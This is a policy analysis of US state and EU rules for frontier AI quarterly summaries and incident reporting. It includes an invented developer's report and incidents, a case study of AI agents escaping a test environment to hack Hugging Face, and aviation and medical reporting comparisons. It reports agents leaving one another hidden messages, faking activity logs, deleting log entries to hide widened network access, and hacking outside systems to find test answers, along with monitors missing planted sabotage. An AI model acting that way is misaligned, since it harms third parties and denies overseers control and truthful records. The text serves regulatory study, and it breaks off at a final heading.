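Larkmoor, an invented developer, is reporting to Cal OES on the first quarter of 2027. Its new internal model is L-9, and its best public model is L-8. The headings below follow the four categories, and the figures are made up.

| Heading | Larkmoor's entry | Would it change an official's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | L-9, in staff use since 12 January, no release planned | Yes: the office did not know the model existed |
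| Difference from public models | L-9 broke into 7 of 10 simulated company networks, L-8 into 1 | Yes: ask at once how Larkmoor protects the weights |
| Benchmark score | 91 percent on a public coding test, against 89 for L-8 | No: the test is near its ceiling |
| Tasks | Writes training code for the next model, L-10 | Yes, if people check little of it |
| Time without human direction | Up to 9 hours, against 40 minutes last quarter | Yes: ask who can stop a run, and how |
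| Expert review | Experts read 35 percent of AI-written changes to the training pipeline, down from 90 percent | Yes: ask for the reason and for more review |
| Monitoring | The automated monitor missed 12 of 200 planted sabotage attempts | Yes: ask what the missed attempts had in common |
| Access | 1,400 employees can use L-9, 25 can copy its weights | Only if security is weak |
| Governance | A safety committee meets monthly | No |
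| Conclusion | Remaining risk is acceptable | No |

Some lines in the report are more informative when combined. The monitor missed 6 percent of the planted attempts. Suppose a harmful change gets through only when the monitor misses it and no expert reads it, and that these two events are independent. At last quarter's level of review, when experts left 10 percent of changes unread, 0.6 percent of harmful changes would have got through (6 percent of 10 percent). With experts reading only 35 percent, the figure is 3.9 percent (6 percent of 65 percent), which is six and a half times as high. This increase could have happened even if Larkmoor's safety committee met every month. The true rate would be higher still if experts overlook some of what they read.

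A line in a report is useful if it would have read differently had things gone worse. The last two entries in the table fail this test, as would a summary that said only, "Larkmoor assessed internal use under its framework and found that existing safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low." Larkmoor could send that summary every quarter, whether experts read 90 percent of the changes or none. SB 53 does not clearly forbid such a summary.

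SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to order Larkmoor to restore the old level of review or hand over its test results. For now, the decisions in the table are about what to ask and how urgently, and Larkmoor could decline to answer. But it would find it awkward to refuse a meeting just after telling the state about a sharp fall in human review.

### Leaks, theft and empty reports

Companies have some reason to fear leaks, but some lines of a report would reveal more than others. A competitor would gain little from Larkmoor's review figure. It would gain more from learning that L-9 exists and can break into company networks, since that would show what is possible and perhaps prompt a race to match it. These are also among the lines an official most needs. Delay and rounding can protect the public version but not the confidential one, which depends on secure storage and a small number of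 readers.

Kwon and Casper note that foreign intelligence services already have reason to target internal models. The weights are worth far more to them than a report, but a spy with access to an office that holds every developer's summaries could learn which company was ahead and where its safeguards were weak. As a precaution, developers could keep the most sensitive material out of the office. Larkmoor, for example, could report that its monitor missed 12 attempts and let officials read how the monitor works on the company's premises. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle comparable secrets, though these regulators have specialist staff and secure facilities that a new office would first need.

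These reports are more likely to fail because lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible than because someone steals them. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold them to their published frameworks. That may deter outright lies, but it does much less to prevent vagueness, since a claim without figures is almost impossible to prove false and a framework describes a company's methods rather than its results. Fixed questions with numerical answers would help more. If every developer had to state what share of AI-written changes an expert had read, a blank would be conspicuous and a false number would be a specific misstatement that the attorney general could pursue. Companies could still choose flattering definitions, so a template would have to define what counts as a change and a review.

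A template cannot show whether the numbers entered in it are true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a METR exercise from May 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline. California may go further, and *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, among the problems the state has yet to address. Eight days after that report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, transparency about automated AI research, and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement. An office deciding when to impose such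 a cap would need figures like Larkmoor's every quarter and a way to check them.

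## Rules for reporting AI incidents

Companies should use incident reports to alert officials within days or hours when something has gone wrong, while quarterly summaries cover how their models usually behave. California and the EU already require these reports, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU deadlines below come from the voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
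|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | When it has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
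| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | As in California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Also the harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause |
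| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential material |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Update every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised totals from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 | No yearly report prescribed |

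### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
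- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording.

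Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. SB 53 was broader as a bill, but amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Part of a broader definition remains in the law's whistleblower chapter, which FindLaw reproduces. There, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the model can be any foundation model, however little computing power went into it. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they speak up, but it doesn't expand what the company must report.

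Two of SB 53's reporting triggers are hard to interpret. One is "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. The other is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Suppose a model attacks a hospital's computers without human oversight and three patients die, though the attack could easily have killed a hundred. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused the three deaths. The company would answer that three deaths are far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't settle which reading is correct.

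The EU's list of harms is longer than those in the American laws. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results: the death of even one person or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaches of fundamental rights could include unlawful discrimination by an AI system, which none of the American laws would cover.

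The Act still requires one of these results to have occurred, and its list does not include hacking. The code fills part of this gap by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) add that the Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

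### Deadlines and the start of the clock

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 3 March, and the company confirms it on 22 March. In Illinois, the report is due on 6 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 22 March, which would make the report due on 6 April.

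New York's rule is slightly less clear than Illinois's. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief. The sensible reading is that the earlier deadline applies, but a company could argue that it may choose either one. Illinois removed the first option, so companies there can't make that argument. As Gluck notes, the reasonable-belief standard can require a report before a company has confirmed any harm. The suspected harm must still meet the threshold in the definition.

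All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and most types of these require an injury or worse to have already happened, so it may not cover an emergency in which nobody has yet been hurt. The urgent report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles AI.

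The EU code gives developers 2 days to file an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report. A shorter deadline for a disrupted power grid than for a death makes sense if the aim is to limit further damage, because a failing grid can go on hurting people while officials wait for the report.

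### What the office receives, and what it publishes

Naming a recipient for incident reports tells companies where to send them. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. In California, the company would at least have known to use the Cal OES portal, which takes both incident reports and quarterly summaries. Members of the public can use the portal too.

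State reports can be very short because none of the three laws requires a developer to name the model, explain the cause or say whether the danger has passed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. DIGIT could add questions by regulation, but Cal OES could not. In the EU, signatories must describe the chain of events, their response and what they recommend that officials do. They must also analyse the root cause and report related patterns, which can include data on near misses. They need to supply only what they know at each stage, so they can meet an early deadline with an incomplete report.

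The public will learn much less, because under the text that CounselStack reproduces, the yearly report from Cal OES will contain only "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it could be almost empty. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state definition, though Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports dozens of recent cases in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. With so few developers, a report that described a single incident in any detail would probably identify the company.

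New York and Illinois ask for more in their yearly reports, including recommended changes to the law. Their offices could therefore point out that a definition left out important events, even if they had received no incident reports.

### Three invented incidents

Larkmoor, the fictional developer whose quarterly report appears above, operates in all three states and the EU and has signed the EU code. The following incidents involve L-8, its public model, so the dispute over whether EU rules cover internal models doesn't matter here.

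In the first incident, a contractor copies L-8's weights to a private server, and nobody is hurt. In the second, during Larkmoor's test of L-8's coding ability, the model gives itself wider access to the company's network and deletes the log entries that would have revealed it. In the third, an L-8 agent helping a utility run a city's power supply misreads sensor data and cuts off power to 200,000 homes for nine hours. A man dies when his ventilator's battery runs out.

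| Incident | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | No report | Report within 5 days under the code |
| Deception during a coding test | Within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | No report unless a listed harm or breach follows |
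| Power cut with one death | Within 15 days, but only if the error counts as loss of control | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 10 days for the death, or 2 if the disruption counts as irreversible |

The largest gap in the American laws is that the theft of the weights would not be reportable by itself. If officials were told of the theft the week it happened, they could warn likely targets and help trace the copy. The theft would become reportable if the thief later used the model to kill someone, but that would be too late for a warning. In the EU, a developer that had refused to sign the code could also argue that the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident did not cover the theft, unless the theft could be considered serious harm to property.

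Whether Larkmoor must report the deception depends first on the purpose of the test. If Larkmoor had designed the test to see whether L-8 would delete its logs, none of the state laws would require a report. This exemption is reasonable because developers run many such tests and might run fewer if they had to file a report each time one elicited deception. But L-8 misbehaved in a test of something else, so the exemption doesn't apply. Larkmoor must then decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decides that the extra access was harmless, the states will never learn that it made that decision.

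In the power cut, L-8 did its assigned job badly, but Larkmoor probably never lost control of it. In Europe, the man's death is enough to make the incident reportable, because the Act covers indirect harm. If he had survived, the duty to report would depend on whether a nine-hour cut was "irreversible", which seems doubtful once the power is back. The EU reporting period starts only when Larkmoor learns that L-8 was involved, which may not happen until the utility tells it. The utility may have to report the outage to its own regulator under other laws.

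### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Laws that require companies to report only actual harm are easier to apply, because a death or a wrecked transformer leaves evidence that they can't easily dispute. Such laws also produce few reports. But a regulator must wait for a fault to cause harm, even if it has already caused many near misses.

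If one in every 200 escapes by an AI agent led to a death, the chance of at least one death after 30 escapes would be 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14 percent. There would therefore be an 86 percent chance that an office told only about deaths had received no reports. If the office were told about every escape, it would have 30 reports and might have noticed that 20 of the escapes began with the same badly configured test server. The one-in-200 figure is made up, but any low rate of harm gives a similar result.

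US aviation adopted near-miss reporting after a fatal crash in 1974. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's history of its reporting system, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

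### What aviation got right

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA licenses them and can punish them. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the work to NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over pilots' licences. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

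NASA's analysts read each report, contact the reporter if something is unclear, and then remove names and other identifying details. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart or a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Researchers look for patterns in the remaining reports, many of which go into a public database. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

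Reporters also receive limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence, except for accidents and crimes, but it can still act on what it learns elsewhere.

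These reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and a pilot who wants immunity has more reason to report than one who simply noticed something strange. The number of lives the system has saved is also difficult to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The best evidence for the system is only that pilots avoided a programme run by the agency that could punish them, but have used an independent one for fifty years.

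The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) supplements compulsory reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, so ASRS can focus on events that did no damage. The frontier AI laws have adopted compulsory reporting but provide no protected channel for voluntary reports of events that did no damage.

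### What went wrong in medicine

Medical reporting suffers from both missing reports and too many poor ones. In a 1986 report, *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting*, the US General Accounting Office found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals. Serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions, the median was still 85 percent.

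The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, which makes reporting near misses compulsory. They have five working days to report an event that requires them to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

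Many of these reports arrive late or lack basic facts. Alexander Everhart and colleagues' *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (2025) examined more than four million reports and found that manufacturers had filed about 71 percent within 30 days and about 9 percent after more than six months. For drugs, Thomas Moore and colleagues' *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports* (2016) found that fewer than half of manufacturers' reports included basic facts such as the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Reports that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA were much more complete.

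The FDA tried to reduce the volume of reports by letting some device makers file periodic summaries instead of individual reports. Christina Jewett, in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019), showed that manufacturers had reported 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to a database that the public could not see. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports for 2016 from one major manufacturer, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019.

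Drug side effects are under-reported partly because reporting depends on busy doctors, who must first suspect that a drug caused a symptom. This should be less of a problem for frontier AI, because developers have logs of what their models did and can employ people to read them. The poor quality of manufacturers' reports is a more worrying precedent, since those companies also had records, staff and a legal duty to report.

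### Too many reports

Companies could reasonably object that a duty to report anything that "could have" caused serious harm would overwhelm the recipient. If ten developers each blocked 500 suspicious actions by their models every week, reporting them all would produce 260,000 reports a year. Most would be about a model that tried to open a file it wasn't allowed to read, and officials might well miss a report of stolen model weights among them.

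This is a strong argument against a vague definition, but a weaker one against near-miss reporting itself. A law could list events that a company can recognise without guessing at what might have happened: someone copied the weights without permission, a model reached a computer outside its test environment, or a model disabled its monitoring. Going by public accounts so far, models have escaped their test environments dozens of times. Developers could report blocked attempts as monthly totals for each type. If the office published those totals, it would avoid the FDA's mistake of keeping summary reports about surgical staplers from the public.

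The office would still need people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. *Trust but Verify* counts how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Penalties and candour

The other common objection is that companies will say less if a report can be used against them. Larkmoor's report on L-8's deception might show that the company had broken its own safety framework and give the attorney general grounds to sue. Failing to report also carries a penalty, but only if the event met the definition, so a cautious lawyer would look hard for reasons it did not.

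None of the three state laws bars the state from using an incident report as evidence, and the risk of reporting depends partly on who receives the report. Illinois sends every report directly to the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. In New York, DIGIT must consider passing reports to the attorney general. California's arrangement is the closest to aviation's, because Cal OES cannot bring a case itself, though it may forward reports.

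A company that voluntarily reported a near miss would also risk having the report made public. California's exemption from public records law covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If Larkmoor told Cal OES about the theft of its weights, which does not meet the definition of such an incident, a journalist could argue that the exemption did not apply. Other exemptions might still protect the report, but a company would want to be sure before sending it. The legislature could fix this by extending the exemption to near misses.

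Giving AI developers the full immunity that pilots get would go too far. A pilot who misreads an altimeter has usually made an honest mistake, but a developer could deliberately remove a safeguard to meet a release date, then report the result to avoid a fine. A large developer also probably fears lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers more than a $1 million fine. The FAA's rule on evidence would be a better model. Under that rule, the state could not use a near-miss report in a case, but it could use the same facts if it found them independently. The protection would not apply to reports of actual harm.

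Companies' opposition to broader reporting has weakened somewhat. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it asked the state in August to toughen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November include expanded incident reporting. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The lower threshold would settle the argument over the three hospital deaths in the state's favour. It would not by itself require Larkmoor to report its stolen weights, because nobody had yet been hurt.

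## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as a test of the reporting laws

In July 2026, OpenAI tested internally how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt.

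SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the EU's reporting duty for almost a year. No event of this size had yet occurred under either.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave one another messages | One team inside OpenAI |
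| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, then repairs the service and restarts the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who do not realise that the agents have been communicating |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has caught and stopped an attack by an AI agent | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public, but not whose agent it was |
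| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Everyone |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells a hearing that SB 53 did not require a report | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and two outside groups publish theirs | |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack when the two companies first spoke. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. For four days, Hugging Face could report the attack without being able to name its source, and OpenAI did not know it had anything to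 report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it.

Shorter deadlines would have made no difference in July. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before all three dates. The delay came earlier, between the break-in and the first alert. OpenAI used automated monitors to read its agents' written reasoning in much of its other internal work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

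### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on harm that did not occur. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the statute's words "causing death or bodily injury" exclude the breach. The clause on catastrophic risk fits in part, because the dangers it covers include a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Hugging Face suffered such an attack, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

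The remaining clause, on deception, does not require an injury. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find doubt about each of its conditions. They wrote in July, when outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every means available to finish the task. The evidence has since become stronger. Mission Local reports that METR, which reviewed the incident with the research group Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published that finding 16 days after the hearing.

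The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly in applying it to this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met.

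The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. An official who wanted a report could have replied that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Cal OES has not taken that view. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

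The office's reading is defensible, but it rests on a prediction about future catastrophes rather than on anything a company or an official could observe. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong. Officials need a report to work out whether an event shows greater danger, but SB 53 requires one only after someone has concluded that it does. The company makes that judgment first, and it has the most to lose from finding greater danger.

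Other parts of SB 53 may still apply to the breach. OpenAI's quarterly summary to Cal OES should cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could include the research model, but the public cannot read it. The law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and he would have a case if OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework, even though no incident report was due. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

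State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. The bill's audits and rules on safety before training might have exposed the weak test environment sooner. But they might also have missed the flaws that OpenAI's agents found, since OpenAI had tested the environment itself and did not know about them.

### What New York, Illinois and Washington would have added

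The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July, and they would probably not have led to a report either, because they define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. If the deception clause had applied, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours under these laws, instead of the 15 days California allows. The report could have been a few lines long. No frontier AI law required Hugging Face to write anything, but it published a post-mortem, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026), within two weeks of its first announcement.

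For later breakouts of this kind, DIGIT could use its rule-making power to require reports without waiting for the legislature.

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to identify such a person when an agent acts on its own. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, but OpenAI chose what to tell them.

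### Did OpenAI have to report to the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission, although some press accounts have linked the report to a different incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) included his remark in its coverage of OpenAI agents taking over a German website in May. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a training firm's site, took the report to be about the website takeover. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which draws on answers from a Commission spokesperson, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and did not report the takeover. GovAI also describes a notification about Hugging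 Face.

The date of the report is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. If that is right, the Commission had at least an informal warning by 21 July. Hennis points out that the Commission has not said when the formal report came or which article of the AI Act it fell under, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met any deadline.

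Bastians and Herbosch think that the Act required a report on this breach, if not on later ones, but others doubt that the Act applied. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how this limit applies to a model that escapes a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI could say that it never chose to test its models on the outside world. The Commission could reply that the agents broke into a real company, whatever OpenAI intended.

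The best argument that the Act applied is that one of the models was no longer in pre-market testing. DIGITAL SME, a European association of smaller technology companies, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe and that its developer therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. By OpenAI's account, agents on that model repeated one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public dataset. Their role was minor, but it connects the breach to a product on the EU market. If an unreleased model did the same thing alone, there would be no such connection, and Küsters's argument would be much stronger. A reporting duty that depends on which of a company's models took part is poorly suited to tests that run several at once.

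Even if the Act covers the models, the breach has to be reported only if it counts as a serious incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and there is no sign of serious damage to property. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition, which leaves only the Commission's non-binding guidance and the voluntary code. OpenAI has signed the code. Hennis notes a recital in the code under which filing a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may have made it easier to file in a doubtful case.

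On 2 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information.

### The other breakouts of 2026

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach. They said OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly and reports only its most serious cases. That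 seems likely, though if OpenAI's account is accurate, the event would not meet the Act's definition under any interpretation.

Other developers had similar trouble:

- **Anthropic** disclosed in the summer that a recent model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names this as one of the two incidents behind the AI Office's requests.
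- **Meta** disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement. Mission Local says that neither Meta's case nor Anthropic's triggered SB 53.
- **Google**'s Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, it announced that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, KQED reports.

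In at least four of these cases, the developer was not the first to disclose the incident, or did so only when asked. Hugging Face announced its own breach, Reuters reported the German website incident, researchers found the RubyGems activity, and a newspaper's question prompted Google's disclosure. The public list therefore includes only the breakouts that somebody noticed. KQED asks how many more have happened at companies that chose not to disclose them, and no US government office has the records to answer.

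### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI published a request to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

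A duty to monitor would address what went wrong in July, when OpenAI had suitable monitors and did not use them. The proposed definition is less convincing because it closely fits the Hugging Face breach but covers little else. It would exclude the RubyGems case, since OpenAI's account of it mentions only public information. It would also exclude the agents' use of the German website as a message board, unless they exposed something confidential there.

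Some observers suspect OpenAI's motives for seeking more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the new costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The Next Web cites the journalist Pranav Dixit's suspicion that OpenAI gets to advertise how frighteningly capable its models are and then take credit for slowing down.

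The moat argument is weaker because SB 53's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which would spare start-ups as long as the amendments kept it. A proposal can also be good even if the motives behind it are mixed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised OpenAI's conduct during the debate over SB 53, but he welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

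OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the definition of a critical safety incident has not changed since. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company extended its request to national rules in September.

### California's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency proposed going further in a report released on 18 November. It had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The governor presented the report as a response to dozens of breakouts.

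The agency recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves in their frameworks. It also recommends widening incident reporting and requiring each developer to have a verified plan for containing and shutting down its models. Under the proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

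An emergency shutdown power would not have protected Hugging Face, because officials could not have ordered a halt to something OpenAI had not noticed. By the time OpenAI connected its tests to the attack on 20 July, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems. The verified containment plans would have had a better chance, since they apply before anything goes wrong. The shutdown power is useful only if officials hear about smaller failures first, so it depends on the wider reporting that the agency also recommends.

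### A trigger that would have worked in May

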